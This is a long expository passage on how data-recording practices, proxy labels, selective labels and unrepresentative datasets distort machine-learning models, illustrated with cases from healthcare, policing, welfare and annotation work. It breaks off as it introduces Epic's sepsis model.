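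Records also affect the illness they describe. Berg and Bowker (1996) report in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* that nurses on a Dutch cancer ward took temperatures every eight hours, matching the staff's shifts, and that a peak on the chart led doctors to give antibiotics. A model trained on those charts would learn how fevers develop in patients whose doctors were acting on the charts, and that pattern may not hold for patients at home.

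### Cost in place of need

Hospital bills are one kind of record that does come close to Garfinkel's instalment book. They use standard codes, cover nearly every treatment and have to add up. This makes them attractive as labels, and the best-known case of a bad proxy label in medicine came from using them that way.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Mullainathan's optimism about fixing biased algorithms is based on this study. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

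The researchers had the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. They used the patients' medical records to count each patient's chronic conditions, a measure of health that did not depend on cost, and compared black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

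The algorithm predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do, and black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the relation between cost and health differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Possible reasons include poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and different treatment by doctors. In the notation used earlier, the model predicted y well, but the gap between y and y* was wider for one group than for the other.

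To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3%, the group that gets help, were black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost, such as the cost of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, and a new label that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

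This supports Mullainathan's view that such faults are easy to fix, but the fix depended on the hospital having a second measure of health on file. That measure is also flawed, because a chronic condition appears in a record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to doctors get fewer diagnoses. If black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was wider than the recorded gap between 4.8 and 3.8.

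The cause is partly organisational. Every patient had a bill because the hospital had to be paid, and a health system that pays for care has its own reasons to care about future costs. But the developers did not have to treat cost as a measure of need.

### Labels only for the cases somebody checked

A bill exists for almost every patient, but many other labels exist only where an official decided to look. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Welfare offices likewise know the result only for the recipients they investigated, and Amsterdam trained a model on such investigations.

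The effect can be large. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 10% of whom have broken the rules. Inspectors pick recipients at random and never make a mistake, but they check half of them in district A and a tenth in district B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True number of cases | 100 | 100 |
| People inspected | 500 | 100 |
| Cases on record | 50 | 10 |
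| Rate if uninspected people count as negative | 5% | 1% |
| Rate among inspected people only | 10% | 10% |

If a developer treats everyone without a recorded case as honest, the trained model will rate people in district A as five times as risky as people in district B. It will underestimate the risk in both districts, and the difference between its estimates will come entirely from the inspectors' timetable.

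The error can then sustain itself. Suppose the office has 600 inspections a year and divides them five to one, following the model's predictions. It makes 500 inspections in A and 100 in B, finds 50 cases and 10 cases, and the new data match the old exactly. Anyone testing the model on the new records would conclude that it works. If the office instead makes every inspection in A, the district the model rates as riskier, it finds 60 cases there and none in B, and the next model will be even more wrong.

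In this example, if the dataset shows who was inspected, the developer can easily correct the error by dropping everyone else, which gives a rate of 10% for both districts. That works because the inspectors chose at random, and real inspectors seldom do. Suppose the inspectors in B follow tip-offs and find 30 cases among the 100 people they visit. Dropping the uninspected people gives a rate of 30%, and counting them as honest gives 3%. The other 900 people could all be honest or all be cheating, so the data alone are consistent with any true rate from 3% to 93%. To narrow that range, somebody has to know how the inspectors choose, or the office has to send some of them to randomly chosen addresses.

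Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way round part of the problem for courts with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 80, of whom 12 fail to return. An analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released, all of whom have labels, and removes the ten the model rates riskiest, as if they had been detained. If fewer than 12 of the remaining 80 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge.

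The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random. An analyst would have to ask someone at the court how it assigns cases. The court's records must also name the judge in each case, so the statistical method depends on both how the court assigns cases and what it records.

### Records that officials have reasons to bend

Unlike the entries in the two districts' records, those in police records cannot be assumed to be correct. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked at 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing systems, which forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. All 13 had also been under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In at least nine, records from the period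 of misconduct appear to have been available to the predictive system.

Police misconduct can falsify crime records. An officer who plants drugs on someone creates a record of a crime that did not happen. A commander who wants better statistics may have officers ignore or downgrade a complaint, so a real crime goes unrecorded or appears less serious than it was. Neither change leaves a blank cell or an impossible value. Richardson and colleagues learned of the misconduct from investigations and court cases, not from the police data. Their study shows that tainted records were available, but not how much they changed any forecast. In several places, too little information was public for anyone to work that out.

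Records can mislead without anybody breaking the law. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) reviews research on how police officers write reports. In one account, by the sociologist John Van Maanen, a sergeant read an officer's report and told him to claim that a suspect had kicked him before he entered the police van, because otherwise there would be a complaint of brutality. The officer rewrote the report twice. Another sociologist, Albert Meehan, applied Garfinkel's idea of the contract to such documents. Officers write arrest reports to make their actions look correct to a court, which can involve selecting, rearranging and sometimes inventing facts.

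Meehan also studied an American suburb where residents pressed the police not to arrest their children, to protect the children's reputations. The police started to watch young people instead and wrote their observations on small cards for internal use, so there were few formal records of juvenile offences. As Trace reports, Meehan concluded that towns with apparently similar levels of juvenile misbehaviour could have very different official rates. A model trained on the official figures of several towns would therefore learn differences in parents' influence over the police.

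Officials can also distort records out of consideration for the people in them. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) spent three months with Toronto's homelessness services for *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*. They interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours, at the city's call centre, with a street outreach team and in shelters. At intake, when a client arrives, staff enter the client's details into a shared database.

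The city restricts what one shelter can see of another's files, partly to protect clients' privacy and partly to give them a fresh start, so tired and frightened people have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Some get annoyed and answer inconsistently. One worker recalled a white client who said he was black when asked his race. Out of respect, staff learn to write down what clients tell them, so one person can appear in the database with several races or genders. Another client arrived straight from hospital, visibly weak and struggling with the stairs, and said he had no medical problems. The worker recorded that answer, let him get to bed and left the matter to a colleague who would have time to build trust.

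Both decisions are easy to defend, and both put false information in the database. The second may be worse for a model, since a sick client's "no" looks the same as a healthy client's. Other errors came from paperwork. Two of the six shelters did intakes on paper, sometimes with old forms that lacked some of the database's questions. Staff typed up the answers later, while clients interrupted to ask for medication or the laundry. When workers forgot a question, some went back and asked it, but others recorded that the client had not answered. A developer might take that entry as a refusal, and a model could then learn patterns about people who refuse from clients who were never asked.

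Records also become fuller over time. Staff update the intake form as they get to know a client, so a file that contains little on the first night may list addictions, illnesses and relatives six months later. If a developer trains a model on the finished files and a shelter uses it on the first night, the forms it receives will be much emptier than those it was trained on. The number of problems on file also depends partly on how long a client stayed and how much the client trusted the staff. Moon and colleagues conclude that the changing nature of client data limits its valid use in predictive models.

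The strength of an ethnography like this one is that a researcher was on site and could talk to the staff. The workers had noticed how weak the client was and could explain why the form recorded no medical problems. No analysis of the database could have connected these two facts. However, an ethnography cannot measure how many of Toronto's files conflict or how much accuracy a model would lose.

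### Crashes that destroy the recorder

Some cases never enter the records, however honest and diligent the staff are. A fleet specialist told Gopinath and colleagues that some crashes destroy the recorder, and estimated that the missing tenth of crashes contained 95% of the fatal accidents.

Given those two figures, if 20 of 1,000 crashes are fatal, the 100 worst crashes leave no data and include 19 of the fatal ones. The team has 900 records with one fatal crash, a rate of 0.11%, while the true rate is 2%. The recorded rate would be one eighteenth of the true rate however many crashes were fatal. Reweighting would not help much, because it would have to rely on the one fatal crash that the recorder survived, which was probably not typical.

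A better-run company with the same devices would lose the same data, but it might notice the gap. The 900 records look complete and may be accurate. Only someone who knows where the recorder sits in the vehicle, or who compares the total with the number of fatal accidents in another source, will discover that records are missing. The same specialist described using artificial scenarios to cover rare events, but a team has to know an event is missing before simulating it.

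The clinic from the first example has a version of this fault. Its label is an emergency admission within twelve months. A patient who dies at home before anyone calls an ambulance has no emergency admission, so the training data count that patient as having stayed well. Finding the error requires a source outside the hospital's records, such as a register of deaths.

### Labels made to a client's order

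Many developers pay a company to have people label images or text, so some labels come from outside an institution's daily work. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) questioned whether these annotators' personal opinions or carelessness explain wrong labels. Their paper, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria.

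At both companies, annotators had little room for their own opinions. The client who ordered the labels chose the categories, managers turned them into instructions, and reviewers checked that annotators followed them. When an image was ambiguous, annotators usually asked what the client would want. The researchers found that most people involved took this arrangement for granted and regarded the choice of categories as a technical matter.

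It matters which explanation is right because they call for different checks. If annotators make independent errors, a developer can have several people label each image and take a majority vote. Five annotators who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. But suppose a client wants photographs of skin marks sorted into "harmless" and "suspicious", with no category for pictures too blurred to judge, and tells annotators to choose "harmless" when in doubt. All five will label a blurred tumour "harmless", and the label will score as excellent on the standard measure of quality, which is how often annotators agree.

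Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) took the argument further in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*. They think research on bias concentrates too much on individual annotators and technical ways to correct them, and that researchers should ask instead who has the power to decide what the data will contain. This is persuasive for the companies they studied, where the annotators could not change the categories, but less so as a general replacement for the study of individual error. When experts label data using their own judgement, they do differ, and a second opinion helps. The insurance assessors in the cascades study, for example, disagreed about the same claim. Fieldwork at two companies can't establish how many bad labels come from individual error and how many from imposed categories.

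### What shows in the data

A competent analyst should find some of these faults in the data itself, but only someone who knows how people made the data will find the ones that leave no trace there.

| Fault | What the dataset can show | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff left a field empty | Blank cells | Whether they forgot, refused or had no reason to ask |
| A person's answers conflict | Contradictions, if the records can be linked | Which answer is true, if any |
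| The label is a poor proxy | A gap between groups, if the data include a second measure of the outcome | Why the institution recorded the label |
| Labels exist only for checked cases | Who was checked, if the data include this | How officials chose whom to check |
| Officials entered something false | Usually nothing | What incentives, orders or habits they had |
| The event destroyed its own record | Nothing | How the recording works, and what other sources contain |
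| The client imposed a bad category | High agreement between annotators | What the instructions said |

The conditions in the middle column depend on earlier decisions about what data to keep. A supplier may delete the column recording who was inspected because it is useless as a feature, and statisticians can then no longer find a fault that would have been easy to detect. Faults are also hidden when a developer fills blank cells with an average value, or when a hospital shares its bills but not its diagnoses. A technical check can therefore fail for an organisational reason even when the method is sound.

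Writing down who recorded what, when and why would certainly help, but people can write down only some of the knowledge in the right-hand column in advance. Galster tried to sort the doctors' questions into a standard list and found them too varied. Doctors wanted to know about a colleague's experience, then about their experience with this procedure, then with this procedure in these circumstances. The person who writes a record cannot foresee which of these details a later reader will need.

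A developer who wants to know why a field is empty or how inspectors choose addresses will therefore usually have to ask someone who works at the institution. Answering takes up the time of nurses, inspectors and shelter workers, who may get nothing from the finished model. This raises Berg and Goorman's question about who does the work and who benefits.

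## Why do developers use data that does not match the place of use?

Developers can ask staff how they made the records only if the institution gives them access. Many don't have that access and use what they can get, usually their own institution's records or a dataset that someone else has published. The supplier in the clinic example had the city hospital's files, so it trained its model on city patients. What a developer can get depends on who holds the records, who may share them and what new ones would cost. The choice of data also depends on what will get published, because researchers can pass over suitable data even when it is free.

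### Records from a few hospitals

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined where the patients whose data was used to build diagnostic models came from. It covered 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that used American patients and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). In 56 of them, at least one group of patients could be traced to a particular state. Of these 56 studies, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. No other state appeared in more than five, and 34 states did not appear at all.

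According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), an article from the researchers' own university, 71% of the 56 studies used data from patients in at least one of the three leading states, and about 60% used data only from patients in those states. About a fifth of Americans live there.

The 71% figure excludes 18 studies that each used data from several states. Including them lowers the share to about 54%, or somewhat more if any of them also used data from the three states. The survey counted studies, not patients, and did not examine whether patients elsewhere were harmed. It still shows that most of the country was nearly absent from the research.

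The main reason seems to be where the researchers work. *Bulk of clinical AI systems' data comes from just 3 states*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that many belong to prestigious academic hospitals on the coasts and can use those hospitals' records. Data sharing can add to the geographic imbalance. Langlotz told Stanford HAI that Stanford had released more free diagnostic datasets than any other centre, and that doing so was expensive. A developer in Ohio who wants free data may therefore get records of Californian patients, while a small hospital that can't afford to release its records stays out of other developers' training data.

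Data availability also affects which problems researchers work on. Kaushal pointed out that someone with data from only three states can build tools for people there, but may never think of a disease that is more common elsewhere. Tests of finished models won't reveal such gaps, because they only cover models that someone has built.

The global distribution of data has changed since then, but it is still uneven. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes an older review of 7,314 studies, which found that 40.8% of datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in March 2026, covers 171 studies of more developed systems. Of the 164 that gave a location, 28.7% drew their patients from China and 18.9% from the United States. None drew them from a low-income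 country, and within China and the United States most patients came from affluent regions or cities. The two reviews count different things, so China's move ahead of the United States may be partly an artefact.

Most clinical models still seem to rely on records that are not public. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, an October 2025 review of 390 clinical models, found that only 16% used accessible open registries. In dementia imaging, *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging* (2025) found that 70% of 75 studies used private or local data, and only 14 studies included two or more groups of patients. A model built this way may work very well in its own hospital, but problems arise when it is used elsewhere, and a researcher with data from only one group of patients cannot foresee them.

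Developers can get data from a wider range of places for some tasks. In 2021, *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reported a test of software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The test used scans from 44 states and 204 cities.

### Permission to share

Sometimes the right records exist, but developers can't easily get them. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) searched for every public image collection that developers could use to train a skin cancer model. They note that public datasets spare developers the computer systems, regulatory approvals, time and money needed to collect images. The developers in India and Africa who collected data from scratch had to find most of these themselves.

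The search found 21 open datasets with 106,950 images, and eight more with restricted access. Six of the eight required approval from an ethics committee or an institution, one required a £75 fee and a licence, and one required an invitation to a competition. Only one open dataset came from Asia alone, and it had 240 images. But of the 63,687 images that Wen and colleagues could count in the restricted datasets, 59,809, or 94%, came from South Korea. Korean patients were therefore scarce in the open data partly because access to their images was restricted. Restricted access does not explain the lack of African patients, since no dataset of known origin, open or restricted, came from Africa.

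The open datasets also contained little information about skin type. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest skin, to type VI, the darkest. Only 2,236 of the open images (2.1%) had a recorded skin type. Another 200 images, all from one dataset, were described only as a group, as type II or III. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI, so a developer who used them to test a model on type VI skin would get a score of either 0% or 100%.

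Some of the other images may show dark skin, but nobody can tell how many without looking through them. A developer who doesn't know which images show dark skin can't give them more weight in training or measure the model's errors on them separately. Wen and colleagues suggest that recording such details takes time, effort and approvals, and that nobody had agreed on which details matter most. But the datasets recorded age and sex for about three quarters of the images. Perhaps staff recorded what they acted on, as they did at the Los Angeles clinic. A dermatologist can see the patient's skin and has little reason to write down its colour.

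Public datasets in other fields come from similar places. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, an August 2026 review of public abdominal scans, found that about 75% of the datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

### Datasets borrowed from other tasks

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that researchers often ignore suitable data that is already free. Cost and permission can't explain this choice. The study looked at benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare their models. Using a public catalogue of machine learning papers, Koch and colleagues grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and checked whether each one used a dataset made for its own task or one borrowed from another.

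In more than half of the 133 research communities, datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use. The share was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Yet in more than half of the communities, at least 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use had been made for the task, so researchers were building suitable datasets but their colleagues were mostly using borrowed ones.

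One likely reason is that developers are rewarded for using famous benchmarks. A high score on one is easy to compare with earlier scores and helps a paper get published, even when a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. The new datasets may also have been smaller or worse, but the study did not examine this.

Use also became more concentrated. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a community uses n datasets x₁, …, xₙ times respectively, with an average of x̄, the coefficient is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2n²x̄. The researchers multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 when all datasets get equal use and 1 when one dataset gets all of it. A community that uses one dataset seven times and three others once each has a coefficient of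 0.60, which was the median in 2020. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses.

Using data collected for a different task is different from using data collected from a different population. Photographs collected for object recognition may be good for training a model to generate pictures, and Koch and colleagues do not consider the practice wrong in itself. But they point out that companies increasingly use benchmark scores to decide whether an algorithm is ready for real use. Research on face recognition, which police forces use, relied on a handful of datasets, several with serious racial and gender biases.

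Heavy use can also separate a dataset from the people it describes. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts the historian Joanna Radin's study of a diabetes dataset from the Pima, a Native American people. Researchers have used the dataset thousands of times as a practice exercise, but taking part in research did not significantly reduce diabetes or obesity among the Pima.

Competitions encourage the same habits, because a prize for the highest score gives entrants little reason to ask whom the data represent. Across 23 medical imaging competitions, 61% of the data lacked demographic information and no competition checked the algorithms for bias against disadvantaged groups, according to an analysis reported by HealthITAnalytics.

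Conferences have since begun to reward data work. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that rewards alone would be enough, because poorer institutions also need money to build datasets. A prize also does not guarantee that anyone will use a dataset. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 172 open datasets in education research and found that 67.4% came from earlier publications, and that one prize-winning dataset appeared in only one paper.

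### The COVID-19 imaging models

All these pressures came together in 2020, when doctors wanted a quick way to diagnose COVID-19 and laboratory tests were scarce in some countries. Chest scans seemed to offer an alternative, so hundreds of research teams trained models to recognise the disease in X-rays and CT scans. Reported accuracy ranged from 88% to 99% among the X-ray models that used the most common types of neural network.

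Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. Their search up to 3 October 2020 found 2,212 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 415, and reading the full texts left 319. Of those, 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed assessment, and none of the 61 had produced a model of potential clinical use.

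Most of the 2,212 papers were off topic, and the reviewers excluded 258 for poor documentation without judging whether the models worked, so 2,212 is not the number of models that failed. Still, a hospital could not safely have used an undocumented model.

One fault was the choice of comparison group. A diagnostic model needs images of people without COVID-19, and 16 of the 61 papers took theirs from a well-known collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. The papers commonly failed to mention the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

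Suppose a team trains a model on images of 1,000 adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 small children without it. A model that labels every adult positive and every child negative would be right every time, both in training and on a test set drawn from the same images. In a hospital where 10% of adult patients have the disease, it would be wrong for 90% of the adults.

Another fault came from what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets, which combine existing datasets under a new name. The maker of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on images the model was trained on. One team thought it had validated its model externally, but its test dataset included both of its training datasets.

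Models could also learn which collection an image came from. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays, and a model could still identify the source of an image almost perfectly. It could even "diagnose" COVID-19 with a score of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A team at the University of Washington tested how this affects a model in a new hospital. The university's Allen School (2021) reports that the team built a dataset in the same way as the published papers and trained several models on it. The models did well on held-back images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Using methods that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on, the team found that the models often relied on text markers at the edge of the X-ray or on how the patient was positioned.

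In the worst case, all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, so source and disease are indistinguishable in the training data. Reweighting doesn't help because the first source has no healthy patients to give more weight to. Janizek said that existing corrections fail when the association is perfect. Taking both groups from one place, which is the usual advice, is not enough to prevent shortcuts. When the team trained models on data from a single region, accuracy dropped by a similar amount on outside images.

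### Rush, repositories and review

Roberts and colleagues partly blame urgency for the unrepresentative data. The disease was new, so there were few images, and 19 of 32 diagnostic models were developed with fewer than 2,000. Assembling a proper comparison group from the same hospitals would have taken time, whereas the children's X-rays were already available to download.

Public repositories made images easy to download but did little to check them. Anybody could upload an image to many of these repositories, often with no proof that the patient had COVID-19. Some images came from journal articles, which tend to show unusual or severe cases. People also lost information as they copied and renamed collections. Many papers referred to the children's dataset by the name of the person who had reposted it. A developer who wanted to compare patients' ages might find no ages in the files.

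Reviewers should have caught some of this. Of the 61 papers, 37 used deep learning. Of those, 29 had no external validation and 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups. Many of the papers were preprints, which nobody had formally reviewed yet, but Roberts and colleagues also excluded several papers from leading journals because their methods were poorly documented. They recommend that journals use checklists and combine reviewers from medicine and machine learning. A radiologist would probably recognise a toddler's chest, while a programmer would be more likely to notice that two datasets overlap.

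Better data would have helped, but it would not have been enough. Of the 61 papers, 32 used private data, usually from hospitals, and 23 of those had reliable labels because a laboratory test had confirmed the diagnosis. Of the 32 that used public data (three used both), 27 had labels of uncertain quality. Still, none of the models trained on private hospital data was fit for use either. Small samples and poor testing affected them too.

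The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave thought hospitals rarely or never used such models clinically, partly because they fear liability and had laboratory tests. Several hospitals did install one of the faulty models, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Such shortcuts also occur outside the pandemic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside a tumour, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, have developed a tool called G-AUDIT to find such risks before training. In one set of images, it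 flagged image height, image width and year of collection as the most likely causes of bias. Height and width are easy to check because every image file has them, but it is much harder to check a fact that nobody recorded, such as skin type in most of the public images.

### What device makers disclose

Authorised products should be a stricter test of data selection than research papers, because they reach patients. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. The public can't easily find out whether the data for most of these devices match the patients.

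*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The summaries omitted demographic information for 95.5% of devices, the number of study sites for 81.6% and the sample size for 53.3%. Where the summaries gave these figures, the medians were four sites and 300 participants.

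Disclosure has improved since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 45.8% of the summaries reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity. All 31 devices in the earlier audit's 4.5% had reported race or ethnicity, so the closer comparison is with the 15.5% of 2024 devices that did so. That share is more than three times as high, although the two teams may have counted differently.

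Lin and colleagues also compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones. The share with an assessment of bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share with test data online rose from 1.6% to 28.4%, but the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

A company that leaves patient details out of its public summary may still have tested its device on a wide range of patients, and may have given the details to the regulator in confidence. But a hospital that reads the summary can't tell this company from one that tested only on the patients who were easiest to recruit.

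Reports of problems with devices already in use don't fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports and found nothing about how representative the training and test data were. Few companies run further studies on patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 of 1,357 cleared AI devices were linked to a registered prospective trial by December 2025.

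### When borrowed data is good enough

Some mismatch may be worth accepting. Collecting data everywhere would be very expensive, and many useful models would never exist if developers had to wait for it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that shared datasets let poorer institutions take part in research, and that only a few organisations can obtain some kinds of data, such as anonymised medical records. Altman, who co-wrote the survey of American states, said researchers still needed to find out whether removing the geographic bias was worth a considerable investment.

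This argument is strongest when developers combine borrowed data with a small local sample. Even Roberts and colleagues warn only against using a public dataset on its own. They recommend adding new data and testing on a separate, carefully chosen group.

A local test can be small. Suppose our clinic runs the supplier's model on 200 of its past patients, half of them rural, and finds that it is right for 82.5% of them. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, small enough to show that the promised 92.5% does not hold at the clinic. For the 100 rural patients alone, the result would be 70%, give or take nine points.

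A model's errors are harder to detect in small groups. If 2% of the clinic's patients have a condition the city hospital rarely saw, the sample of 200 contains about four of them. A model that is wrong for half of these patients contributes only two of the 35 errors the clinic finds, so the clinic is unlikely to notice the problem. Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty. If 5% of patients have an emergency admission, the sample contains about ten, and a model that missed five of them and made no other mistakes would still be 97.5% accurate.

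So it makes sense to economise by using data from elsewhere when the mismatch is likely to affect many patients visibly, when mistakes are easy to correct, or when there is good reason to think that the features relate to the outcome in the same way in both places. Bleeding in the brain probably looks much the same in Ohio as in California, whereas emergency admissions, as in the clinic example, also depend on how far away the hospital is. Even with scans, a different machine or a marker in the corner can matter when the disease looks the same, as it did with the COVID-19 models.

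The errors also often fall on someone other than the party that saves the money. The supplier avoids the cost of collecting rural records, while the clinic's nurses ring the wrong people and some rural patients get no call. The clinic could still accept this for a lower price, but only if it knew what it was accepting. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined the public documents for 14 medical AI products. For nine of them, the documents named neither the countries nor the kinds of clinic or hospital that the training data came from. A clinic that bought one of those nine would not know which patients to put in the local sample.

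## What happened when medical systems were used in the field?

A clinic that tests a model on its past patients' records learns how well the model handles those records, but not whether staff will produce the same kind of records on a busy morning or what they will do with the model's answers. Researchers have followed a few medical systems closely enough to examine both.

### Photographs the system refused to read

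Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand has about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics where Google had installed a system to read the photographs on the spot.

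Before Google's system, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got the results one to two weeks later. Most nurses could tell when an eye was diseased but not how severe the disease was. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in tests and could in principle give an answer within ten minutes. Several nurses also hoped it would back up their own readings, which doctors often dismissed.

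Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. The system ran over the internet, and one nurse said staff had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

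The algorithm had already done well on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. Sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test catches, was 97% for the algorithm and 74% for human graders. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a test clears, was 96% for the algorithm and 98% for the graders. The images came from the right country and screening programme, but all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test left out the kind of photograph that later caused trouble. The people who set aside the unreadable images knew that clinics produced them, and any nurse could have told them about the lighting.

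Conditions in the clinics seem to have mattered a great deal. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the model rejected 8% to 39% of images in Thailand. That range is probably across clinics, which would mean the same model's rejection rate was nearly five times as high in one clinic as in another. MDedge describes an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may have differed too, but training the people who take the pictures could be cheaper than building a new model.

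### What the later results answer

The system remained accurate in use. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image. Their specificities were almost identical.

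Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on a random sample of 4,537 of them. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so none of those patients got an all-clear. Random sampling avoids the problem of selective labels. If specialists had examined only the patients the system referred, nobody would have known how many cases it missed.

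The Thai study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a prospective accuracy study, almost certainly this one. Both papers therefore seem to describe the same rollout, so these results don't show that the clinics solved their earlier problems. The system could read photographs well and still cause frustration in the clinics. It referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

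The benefit to patients depends on what happens after a referral. Suppose the system can't read the photographs of a fifth of the people who have the disease, and catches 91.4% of the rest. If everyone with unreadable photographs sees a specialist who misses nobody, the programme finds 93.1% of cases. If none of them go, it finds 73.1%. Whether they go may depend on getting a day off work and a lift, which no test of the model measures.

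The proposed remedies were both technical and organisational. Google's team considered both adjusting the model to handle imperfect images and training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Google later advised in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that data quality matters more than volume, and that training data should reflect real-world variety, including differences in quality. *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, by Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and Amornpetchsathaporn, describes a later Thai project that combined the screening with a way to follow up referrals.

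### Sepsis as doctors had recorded it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes software used by 56% of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model to warn of sepsis before it developed. Epic built the model on pooled data from three health-care organisations, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

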